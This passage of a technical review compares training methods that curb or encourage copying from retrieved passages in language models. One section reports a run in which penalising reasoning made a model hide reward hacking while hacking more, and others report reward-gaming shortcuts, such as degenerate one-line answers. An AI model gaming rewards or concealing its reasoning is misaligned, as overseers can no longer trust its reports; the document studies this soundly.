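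This can't be the whole explanation, because a model reaches the lowest average loss when its probabilities match people's choices exactly, and sampling from that model would copy about as often as people do. Yang and colleagues compared two collections of conversations that differ in how often people copied. They counted a reply as heavily copied if its longest common subsequence with the supplied knowledge made up more than 70% of the reply. In Holl-E, a set of conversations about films, 73.4% of the human replies were heavily copied, partly because the collectors sometimes used the same film comment as both the knowledge and the reply. A model trained on these conversations copied heavily about as often, in 67.3% of its replies. In Wizard of Wikipedia, whose collectors told people not to save time by copying text, only 5.5% of the human replies were heavily copied, compared with 52.3%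 of the model's.

Some of that excess probably comes from decoding. If 40% of people would continue with the passage's next word and the other 60% would be split among a dozen alternatives, a model that always picks the most probable word will copy every time. Yang and colleagues found more copying when they searched more widely for a high-probability reply, and less when they sampled. Changing the training reduced it much further.

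### Penalising the next word of the passage

Likelihood training raises the probability of the correct token without singling out any wrong one. *Unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, adds a penalty for particular unwanted tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ) − α × Σ Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here yₜ is the reference answer's token at step t, c is an unwanted token at that step, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the penalty before weighting by α, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.05. In the original version, the unwanted tokens at each step can include any token that has already appeared in the input or the reply, except the correct next token.

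That is too broad for a reply that should draw on a passage. At the point where the person writes "in", the unwanted tokens would include "1932", which the reply needs one step later. Yang and colleagues' method, multi-level adaptive contrastive learning (MACL), penalises just one token from the supplied knowledge at each step, the wrong one with the highest probability. In the lighthouse example, that would be "to" after "It was converted" and "The" after "1932." The method also multiplies each penalty by a weight that depends on the probability:

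weight = 1 + cos(π × (1 − p(c)))

When α is 4, as in the experiments, a wrong token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 18 to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 2.8, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds almost nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that would probably have started or continued a copy, and the penalty fades once they become unlikely.

This penalty still works from the person's words, so the model gets no practice with the copied replies it would write by itself. MACL's other level supplies them. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and had it write 32 candidate replies for each conversation. They kept the 16 with the longest common subsequence with the knowledge, and used them as bad examples in a loss that compares whole replies:

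loss = −log [e^cos(x, y) ÷ (Σ e^cos(x, y′) + 2 × Σ e^cos(x, y⁻))]

In this formula, x is the model's numerical representation of the conversation and the knowledge, y represents the person's reply, y′ the replies in the same batch of training data, and y⁻ the heavily copied ones. The cosine measures how similar two representations are, from −1 to 1. The loss falls as the person's reply moves closer to its conversation and the copied replies move away, and the copied replies count double.

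The table gives results for BART-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia. ScaleGrad adjusts training to favour words that are not in the knowledge text given to the model. SimCTG is meant to prevent dull, repetitive text by making the model's representations of different tokens more distinct.

| Training method | Heavily copied replies, familiar topics | Heavily copied replies, new topics | BLEU-1, familiar topics |
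|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 52.3% | 54.8% | 23.7 |
| SimCTG | 52.6% | 54.1% | 23.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 25.2% | 27.0% | 23.3 |
| ScaleGrad | 21.4% | 23.8% | 22.3 |
| MACL | 7.9% | 7.8% | 22.5 |

MACL came close to the human rate of 5.5%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, since the method chooses its bad examples by the longest common subsequence, which the researchers also used to measure success. Human annotators provided a more independent check on a sample of 100. They marked a reply only if it obviously copied the knowledge and also read as unnatural and out of place. They marked 55% of replies after likelihood training and 9% after MACL.

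The token penalty and the loss on whole replies both reduced copying. Without the penalty, 37.8% of replies were heavily copied, and without the reply loss, 22.5% were. The reply loss helped only because of the copied examples. When the researchers left these out and contrasted the person's reply only with others in the batch, 22.4% of replies were heavily copied, practically the same as without the loss.

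MACL's lower BLEU-1 score is weak evidence that its replies were worse, because heavily copied replies were longer and contained more words from the knowledge, so they matched more words in the reference answers. In pairwise comparisons on 100 test conversations, five annotators judged MACL's reply more coherent than SimCTG's in 35.2% of cases and less coherent in 5.0%, with ties in the rest. They preferred MACL's reply as the one that made them want to continue the conversation in 45.2% of cases, and SimCTG's in 8.4%. MACL's margins over the stronger methods were smaller, and 70.4% of the coherence comparisons with unlikelihood training were ties.

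Yang and colleagues write that MACL consistently outperformed every other method, but it lost to SimCTG on informativeness, 22.0% to 25.0%. Annotators judged which reply contained more knowledge, so a method that copies less is at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues also argue that too much knowledge is out of place in casual conversation. Annotators did not rate accuracy, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the rewording introduced mistakes.

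On Holl-E, MACL reduced the share of the model's replies with heavy copying from 67.3% to 49.6%. People copied heavily in 73.4% of their replies, so the method moved the model further from how people wrote. Anyone who wants a model to imitate good human replies would first need to check how much copying those replies contain.

### Training on passages that do not help

The knowledge in MACL's training data was always suitable for the reply, so the model could learn to adapt a sentence but never had to leave one out. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, kept the ordinary likelihood loss and changed the passages. Before each training question, they placed the top search result, a low-ranked result, or a passage retrieved for a different question, each with equal probability. The reference answer stayed the same.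 When the passage is unrelated to the answer, following it leads to bad predictions, so the shortcut that lowered the loss in the lighthouse example now raises it.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B this way. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered that Steve Burton played Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. It answered incorrectly when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who had played Cooper Barrett. When the researchers analyzed such failures, they found several kinds of error, including copying an irrelevant answer from the passage and inventing an answer.

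A thousand examples were enough to teach the model to disregard useless passages when answering questions that need one fact. With random passages, the trained model did about as well as a model fine-tuned without any passages, and with the top search result it did better, so it still used the useful ones. Questions that need several facts took more preparation, because the training data had to include the intermediate questions and a passage for each. A larger OpenAI model wrote these steps. If the dataset listed the intermediate answers, the researchers checked the steps against them. Otherwise, they kept the steps only when five attempts all led to the correct final answer.

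If neither a random passage nor the model's memory contains the answer, training on that passage teaches the model to produce a fact it has no basis for. Yoran and colleagues removed the single-fact questions that the larger model could not answer, but they acknowledge that the model in training may not have known all the rest. They also measured accuracy on short answers, so their scores don't show whether a longer reply would still include surplus sentences.

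*GLM-Dialog* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a Chinese dialogue model with 10 billion parameters to classify retrieved passages as helpful or unhelpful, as well as write replies from them. In one example, the search for a conversation about the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, returns text about Victor Hugo. To create such cases deliberately, a program looked for people and things that a conversation might be referring to, picked the doubtful matches and added their Wikipedia descriptions to the prompt. The model then learned to predict the reference reply and classify the passages at the same time. A small additional network did the classification using the model's internal representation.

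Annotators rated replies to 100 conversations from several versions of the model. Adding the classification task raised the average rating for informativeness from 1.63 to 1.77 and lowered the one for hallucination from 0.17 to 0.14, while coherence hardly changed (1.73 to 1.76). Further training on conversations that the classifier had helped select improved all three ratings. The ratings don't distinguish copied from reworded text, so the experiment is better evidence for training on noisy passages in general than for any claim about copying.

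LoongRL, a 2025 method described by Fang and colleagues, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It takes short questions that require several facts and pads their prompts with distractor text. The padding makes the task harder, but a reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalise the model for copying distractor text before it answers.

### A reward that separates evidence from filler

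Fang and colleagues' own method, GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), scores the reasoning trace as well as the answer:

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × Overlap₃(trace‖key evidence) − 0.3 × Overlap₃(trace‖distractor text)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overlaps are three-token overlap rates, but windows found in both parts of the prompt do not count towards the penalty. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training favours those with higher rewards.

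With these weights, accuracy counts more than overlap: a correct answer scores at least 0.7, even if the whole trace consists of distractor text, and a wrong answer scores at most 0.1. The overlap terms matter most when all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, because accuracy then doesn't distinguish between them.

GEAR applies to reasoning traces, but the lighthouse replies can stand in for very short ones. The overlaps below use three-word windows.

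| Text | Overlap with key evidence | Overlap with distractor text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A, the useful quotation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Reference answer, "It went electric in 1932." | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded festival | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Output B, with the festival copied | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Whole passage | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

As intended, the reward is higher for a reply that quotes the useful evidence than for one that copies the irrelevant passage about a festival. But it is also higher for quoting the evidence than for paraphrasing it, and a reply that paraphrases the festival passage scores as well as one that leaves it out.

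To compute the reward, a program must know which text is key evidence. Of the 3,200 training problems, 1,000 came from *GSM-Infinite*'s arithmetic generator and 1,000 from PhantomWiki, which generates encyclopedias about fictional people and asks questions that connect several articles. Both generators record where the evidence is. For the other 1,200, Fang and colleagues started from ordinary web documents and chose the evidence before there was a question:

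1. A language model discards unsuitable documents, such as product listings, and works out what types of question the others could support.
2. A program cuts each document into chunks of 1,024 characters and picks one to three of them at random as the key evidence. Everything else becomes distractor text. A language model then writes a question that those chunks can answer, with a short answer and supporting quotations.
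3. A language model answers the question again from the chosen chunks alone. If the two answers differ, the researchers drop the question.

This avoids the expense of having people mark evidence by hand, but the labels are rough. The last step confirms only that the chosen chunks are enough to answer the question, so other chunks may be useful too. Another chunk might repeat the same fact in different words or define a term in it, and training would penalize the model for quoting that chunk. Chunks of this size also contain sentences that aren't needed to answer the question. The whole lighthouse passage would fit into one, so the sentence about the herring festival would count as key evidence and quoting it would earn a small bonus.

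The method also limits the tasks a developer can train on. Answers had to be a single number or a short phrase so that a program could check them. This excludes summaries, advice and most of the longer replies in which readers encounter irrelevant copying. When the task is to summarize a whole report, it isn't clear that any fixed part of the text should count as a distractor.

### What the reward achieved

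Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on benchmarks not in the training data. The table shows average scores before training and after reinforcement learning with three reward combinations: the accuracy reward alone, accuracy plus the evidence reward, and accuracy plus both the evidence reward and the distractor penalty.

| Model and maximum prompt length | Before training | Accuracy only | Accuracy and evidence reward | Full GEAR |
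|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 32,000 tokens | 68.7 | 78.5 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| 35B-A3B, 32,000 tokens | 73.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| 27B, 32,000 tokens | 75.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 9B, 128,000 tokens | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| 35B-A3B, 128,000 tokens | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| 27B, 128,000 tokens | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

GEAR had the best average in every row, but most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy. For the 9B model at 32,000 tokens, that training added 9.8 points and GEAR added another 2.8.

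The training prompts were no longer than 32,000 tokens, so the gains at 128,000 show that the effect carries over to longer prompts. Fang and colleagues also conclude that GEAR helps more as prompts get longer, since its advantage over accuracy-only training is bigger in all three of the lower rows. But the 128,000-token averages include a fifth benchmark, AA-LCR, which has no shorter problems, and GEAR did particularly well on it. On the four benchmarks tested at both lengths, the advantage grows from about 2.8 to 3.6 points for the 9B model and from 2.1 to 2.7 for the 35B-A3B model, but shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9 for the 27B model.

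The researchers measured copying in the 35B-A3B model with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Ruler is an artificial retrieval benchmark, and LongBench-v2 uses realistic documents.

| Training | Ruler: overlap with prompt | Ruler: trace length in tokens | LongBench-v2: overlap with prompt | LongBench-v2: trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% | 4,290 | 24.9% | 5,657 |
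| Accuracy only | 35.7% | 2,808 | 27.2% | 4,677 |
| Accuracy and evidence reward | 36.6% | 5,727 | 28.5% | 6,833 |
| Full GEAR | 27.0% | 2,066 | 22.6% | 3,989 |

Accuracy-only training shortened the traces but didn't consistently reduce the share of copied text. GEAR reduced both the length and the share. However, the share counts text copied from anywhere in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the remaining copying was more selective. Testing that would require comparing the grounding ratio before and after training.

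Copying less did not always improve answers, either. On LongBench-v2, which uses realistic documents, the same model scored 61.3 both before training and after GEAR, despite the lower overlap and shorter traces. The version with the evidence reward alone copied most and scored slightly higher, at 62.1. GEAR's gains over accuracy-only training for this model came mostly from Ruler and GraphWalks, a benchmark that asks models to follow paths through a graph described in text. At this length, the evidence that copying less improves accuracy therefore comes largely from artificial tasks.

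### Why each half fails alone

For the 9B model at 32,000 tokens, the evidence reward alone lowered the average from 78.5 to 73.4, and the distractor penalty alone lowered it to 72.0. Together they raised it to 81.3.

Fang and colleagues explain the first failure by noting that a model that copies everything also copies the key evidence. The formula only partly supports this explanation, because the overlap is a share of the trace and copied filler dilutes it. The whole lighthouse passage has an overlap of 0.24 with the key evidence, much less than output A's 1.00 but more than the zero for a model's own words. Copying anything from the prompt therefore tends to earn slightly more reward than original reasoning, and repeating the evidence earns more still. If a model wrote output A three times in a row, its overlap would be 0.82, so it would keep most of the bonus while tripling the length.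 Repetition fits the measurements at least as well as indiscriminate copying does, since the evidence reward doubled the length of the Ruler traces compared with accuracy-only training but hardly changed the overlap rate. The worst losses were on GraphWalks, where the 9B model's score fell from 88.9 to 73.8.

With the penalty alone, a model can be penalized for quoting but never rewarded for it. It can't always predict whether a sentence will be relevant, so the safest course is to quote nothing, not even the conditions it needs for the next step. The researchers give the same explanation, which is plausible, but they report no overlap figures for this version that would confirm it.

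The balance between the two terms also matters. The 9B model averaged 78.4 with both weights at 0.1 and 78.6 with both at 0.3, no better than with accuracy-only training. With the penalty raised to 0.5 and the evidence reward left at 0.1, the average was 80.5, only slightly below that of the chosen weights. Longer windows worked slightly less well, averaging 80.0 for five tokens and 79.8 for ten, probably because they produce fewer matches to learn from. All these comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen weights may suit those tests somewhat better than others. The two larger models also improved, which makes it less likely that the whole gain is due to tuning.

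### Does the reasoning change, or only the writing?

GEAR's penalty applies to the words in a trace. A model could reduce the penalty by attending less to distractor text, but it could also do so by rewording that text or doing the same work without writing it down.

 

In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list. Before accuracy-only training or GEAR, it spent all its tokens copying the list. After accuracy-only training, it stopped copying the list but repeated one candidate word until it ran out of tokens. After GEAR, it described a procedure (remove the dots, count the words, sort them, take the top three), named the three correct words and finished in 2,920 tokens, with an overlap of 0.6%. The published excerpts don't show it doing the counting. The model may have estimated the frequencies internally, in which case the written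 procedure is a poor record of how it got the answer.

Models are getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better before reinforcement learning can also reason better without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model through its reasoning. Either ability would help a model avoid a penalty on wording without changing much else.

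A penalty can change a model's wording without stopping the behaviour it targets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused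 the drop in mentions.

GEAR differs from this because it penalises copied text in a trace, which is itself part of the problem. Copied text uses up tokens, and removing it saves them whatever happens inside the model. Talk of hacking is only a sign of the hack, so a model can stop mentioning the hack and still carry it out. In Google's run, the unwanted behaviour became more common as the words disappeared, whereas GEAR's models answered more questions correctly on benchmarks they had not trained on. There would be little reason to expect that improvement if GEAR had merely taught the models to disguise their copying.

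The higher accuracy could come from shorter traces, which are less likely to reach the token limit before the answer, even if distractor text misled the models as often as before. Researchers could test this with an insertion experiment, in which they change a number in the distractor text, leave the key evidence alone, and compare how often the final answer changes before and after training, using only traces that finish within the limit. If GEAR made the models better at ignoring distractor text, their answers should change less often after training.

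The penalty may also make traces less useful to people who read them. A model that writes "The nearby harbour hosts a herring festival, which doesn't matter here" has considered the sentence about the festival and correctly rejected it, but GEAR still penalises the quotation. After enough training, the model might leave out such remarks, and readers couldn't tell whether it had rejected the sentence or never taken it into account.

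## Whether copying makes answers more faithful

Long and colleagues train models to copy more from the supporting passage, reasoning that a model that repeats its source has fewer chances to misstate it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* accepts that copied sentences are usually faithful but disputes that copying more makes a model better. A model can raise its faithfulness score by copying more while the sentences it writes in its own words remain just as unreliable.

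### The trade-off in summaries

Researchers first encountered this problem in automatic summaries. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more common as models move further from the wording of the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues then asked in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) how much of the field's progress on faithfulness came from copying more.

Ladhak and colleagues used Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines. They sorted the pairs into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from the source, and trained a copy of the BART model on each group. The model trained on the least copied headlines wrote headlines with 50.3% coverage, which annotators rated faithful 71.8% of the time. The model trained on the most copied headlines had 86.9% coverage, and annotators rated its headlines faithful 89.2% of the time. A line through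 the four results shows how much faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copying. A method improves what the researchers call *effective faithfulness* only if its result is above that line.

The last column of the table gives the height of the line, estimated by joining neighbouring points. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and DAE training skips words that an automatic checker marks as unsupported.

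| Method | Coverage | Rated faithful | Expected at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all pairs | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation and DAE training were both more faithful than ordinary training, but they also copied more, and neither reached the line. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but on Gigaword the extra copying explains little of loss truncation's 3.8-point gain. The line rises by only about 0.6 points between a coverage of 76.1% and 79.6%. Ordinary training starts well below the line, perhaps because its examples mix very different amounts of copying.

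The paper's own method, the selector, takes a headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a trained classifier accepts as faithful. Its headlines copied much less than those from ordinary training and were about as faithful. When human ratings replaced the classifier, faithfulness reached 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6%. The 98.0% is optimistic because the same ratings chose the headlines and scored them, but it suggests that a faithful, less copied headline was often available.

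### The case for copying more

Long and colleagues begin with RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. Six models answered 839 questions from supporting passages, and the models that copied more, as measured by coverage and density, had fewer words marked as unsupported.

The correlation rests on only six models, which differ in size, training and much else. A better model might copy more and also make fewer mistakes for unrelated reasons. *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a paper on the other side of the dispute, provides stronger evidence for the same link. It sorts 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth by how much of their wording matches the passages. People had marked errors in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others, and the error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the least copied tenth to 0.6% in the most copied tenth. The link therefore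 holds for individual sentences, but this doesn't show that a model which copies more becomes more careful with the sentences it words itself.

To get answers with a lot of copying, Long and colleagues wrote three prompting methods:

- *CP-Order* has the model extract relevant sentences from the passage word for word and put them in a sensible order.
- *CP-Link* does the same but lets the model add transitions of up to 15 words.
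- *CP-Refine* has one model write an answer and another review it for copying, faithfulness and relevance, for up to five rounds.

None of these methods reliably keeps out a surplus sentence. The extraction prompt for CP-Order and CP-Link asks for highly relevant sentences but also tells the model to "err on the side of inclusion", and the CP-Order prompt then requires the model to use every sentence it extracted. In CP-Refine, the reviewer can object to irrelevant text, but the loop ends as soon as this score reaches 0.99:

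copying score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of 0.4 and (density^0.25 ÷ 4)

In the lighthouse example, output A (the useful quotation) and output B (which adds the herring festival) both score 1.0. Either would end the loop. The reference answer, "It went electric in 1932", scores about 0.74, so the writer would have to revise it to copy more.

With Llama-3.1-8B, answers averaged 70.7 on two automatic faithfulness checkers with a plain instruction to rely on the passage, 88.7 with CP-Refine, and 91.4 with CP-Order. Part of that increase arises because such checkers readily rate copied text as faithful. A separate judging model compared pairs of answers for altered facts and for unsupported connections between facts. On this test, CP-Link did worse than the plain instruction with three of the four models, and its ratings were lower for connections than for altered facts. The copied sentences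 were presumably accurate, so the short transitions between them probably caused the low ratings.

### Training on 365 examples

Long and colleagues then trained models, called CopyPasteLLM, to prefer such answers. For each of 365 questions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote six candidate answers, three with the copying methods and three with ordinary prompts. Automatic filters removed weak candidates, including irrelevant ones, and a judging model ranked the rest. If the dataset had an answer key, the researchers added the right answer to the end of the best copying candidate and wrong answers to the end of the other copying candidates. They trained on the resulting pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

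The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with counterfactual (deliberately false) passages. A model is scored as correct if it picks the option the passage supports.

| Model | Best competing method | CopyPasteLLM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% | 24.5 |

The largest gain is partly due to weaker competition, because the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B omits Context-DPO, the strongest competing method on the first two models. CopyPasteLLM also had an advantage on this benchmark, FaithEval, which supplied 241 of its 365 training examples. The researchers left those questions out of the test, but the remaining ones are of the same kind. Context-DPO was trained on 18,000 examples from a different benchmark, ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM was not trained on ConFiQA's counterfactual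 questions, but its Llama-3-8B version scored 5 to 9 points higher on them than the best competing method that had not been trained on them either, so a smaller gain does carry over to a new benchmark.

A counterfactual test measures whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. GPT-4o, which is older but far more capable than these models, scored 47.5% on FaithEval, so a low score can reflect a tendency to reject false passages. Developers of retrieval systems usually want the model to follow the passage, but a user whose search returns a fabricated page would be better off with a model that rejects it. Long and colleagues also tested unaltered passages, and average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%, so the training did more than make models repeat false statements.

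The model had to reply with a single letter in these accuracy tests, so they measure how the training affects which option it picks and can't show that copying makes a written answer more faithful. The appended answers also accounted for much of the gain. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on ConFiQA, removing them often brought accuracy back close to the untrained model's. Removing the copying candidates lowered accuracy too, which is the best evidence that the copying itself helped. But this comparison may overstate the effect of copying. The method appends wrong answers only to copying candidates, so removing those candidates may also have removed the contrast between right and wrong answers.

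### When accurate quotations mislead

An answer made entirely of true quotations can still give a false impression. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that only extract text. Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

Most of the problems involved lost context. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 10.7% a connecting word or fragment lacked the text it depended on. Less often, a pronoun referred to the wrong thing (3.9%) or the summary joined fragments into a claim that wasn't in the article (1.1%). One system took "More than 200 climbers have died" from an article about Mount Everest and followed it with "to clean up the trash", from a different sentence, although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

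The 30.3% therefore includes many summaries that are confusing rather than false. The systems were also older extraction programs, which cannot repair a dangling pronoun as a language model can. But the study identifies an error that checking each sentence separately would miss. Suppose the lighthouse passage had gone on to describe the harbour's fog signal and then said, "It was replaced in 1950." A reply that copied this sentence immediately after the one about electric light would lead readers to think the lighthouse was replaced, even though every sentence in the reply matched the source.

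### Why rewarding supported sentences encourages copying

Developers also use faithfulness as a training reward. A checker program estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence of an answer, and the reward is the share of sentences that score at least 0.5. *Copying Is Not Grounding* shows why this reward favours copying.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which the model copied n_c and worded the other n_a itself. The second kind are *authored sentences*. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and s_a the share of authored ones. The reward is the number of supported sentences divided by the total:

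R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

Let ρ (rho) be the copied share, n_c ÷ n. The authored share is then 1 − ρ, and the reward becomes:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same. In answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave to ASQA questions before training, the checker found 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones unsupported, so s_a is about 0.85 and s_c about 0.96. With 30% of sentences copied, the reward is 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.883. With 70% copied, it is 0.927. To reach 0.927 while still copying 30%, the model would have to cut the unsupported share of its authored sentences from about 15% to about 9%.

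Authored sentences were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones across all four models and all four sets of questions examined. The incentive also extends to close paraphrase. Among authored sentences from two of the models, the checker accepted 91.4% of the third whose wording was closest to the passage and 74.8% of the third whose wording was furthest from it.

### What models learned from the reward

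The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. As in GEAR's training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable. The researchers prompted the model to answer in its own words, so heavy copying went against the instructions.

They also tried two safeguards. A *KL penalty* discourages the model from moving far from its original probabilities, and a copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of the answer's words that are copied. In the table, a word counts as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the reply.

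| Training | Reward | Copied words | Answer length in words | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Without a safeguard, the model got almost the maximum reward by writing very short answers that were mostly copied. After training, 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. A penalty for copying stopped this, but the model then declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

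The largest rise in copying came without a KL penalty, which many developers would include. With the penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied no more than before, but it declined more than twice as many questions. The derivation explains why copying earns reward, but other shortcuts may earn more. Llama-3.1-8B, trained without safeguards, ended up copying just 4.6% of its words. Its most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

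### Authored-Sentence Credit

*Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), the method proposed in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, replaces the reward for the whole answer with a credit for each sentence. A sentence must pass three tests:

1. Less than half of its words belong to copied runs of five words or more.
2. The question alone does not support it. This excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song's release.
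3. The passages support it, with a checker probability p above 0.5.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. Otherwise its credit grows with the checker's confidence:

credit = 1 − ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26, and 0.95 gives 0.93. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers to that question:

advantage = (credit − average credit) ÷ standard deviation of the credits

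(A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the sentence more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so a copied sentence benefits when the sentences around it are good. In a sample of answers, ordinary GRPO would have barely distinguished copied sentences from authored, supported and informative ones. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have raised 72.0% of the former and 75.5% of the latter.

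The next table applies ASC to six sentences about the lighthouse, as if they were the only ones in the group. It assumes a checker probability of 0.95 for the two sentences that pass.

| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was converted to electric light in 1932." | Copied | 0 | −0.7 |
| "The nearby harbour hosts a herring festival every August." | Copied | 0 | −0.7 |
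| "The lighthouse became electric." | The question alone supports it | 0 | −0.7 |
| "The last keeper retired that year." | Unsupported | 0 | −0.7 |
| "It went electric in 1932." | Passes | 0.93 | +1.4 |
| "Each August there is a festival for herring down at the port." | Passes | 0.93 | +1.4 |

The method discourages output A's useful quotation as strongly as a made-up claim about the keeper. It also encourages the reworded festival sentence as strongly as the correct answer, because none of the three tests checks for relevance.

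### Results and human checks

The researchers trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth and tested each on those two sets and three others. A model from another family judged whether the passages supported the authored sentences. The table gives averages over the five sets.

| Model | Unsupported share of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words |
|---|---|---|---|
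| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% |

The error rate fell in all 20 combinations, by a median of 38%, and the models wrote a median of 46% more supported sentences of their own. So a model's own writing can become more reliable without the model copying more.

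The copy test contributed less to accuracy than these figures suggest. A simpler method that also scored sentences individually, but tested only whether the passages supported them, had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Models trained with the simpler method copied more than the original models did, and most wrote no more supported sentences of their own. ASC mainly increases the amount of supported original writing. The plain reward with a KL penalty did slightly better than ASC on the share of all sentences, including copied ones, that had support. According to the checker used in training, that share was 92.7% with the plain reward, 90.6% with ASC and 83.5% before training.

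Two annotators checked the result without knowing which model had written each sentence. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after ASC. They labelled 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC. This reduction of about a quarter confirms the improvement but suggests that it is smaller than the 38% calculated from the judging model's labels for Llama-3.1-8B on the same question set.

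The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. This difference could easily be due to chance. Two judging models rated the answers about equal.

ASC also made models answer questions they should have declined. The original models declined 575 questions, and the judging model judged that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of those cases. After ASC, the models answered most of these questions. When the judging model compared 181 of these answers with the original refusals, it usually rated the refusal higher, and ASC's win rate was only 32.3%. The researchers suggest combining ASC with a method that teaches models when to decline. They trained no model larger than 9 billion parameters, so the effect on the strongest current models is unknown.

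### Support without relevance

One of the paper's sample answers shows the relevance gap. Asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, Qwen3.5-4B after ASC training correctly explains the state and federal tax rules, then adds that winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. The added sentence has nothing to do with tax rates, but it earns credit because the passage supports it and the model used its own wording. The model's answer before training did not mention the payment schedule.

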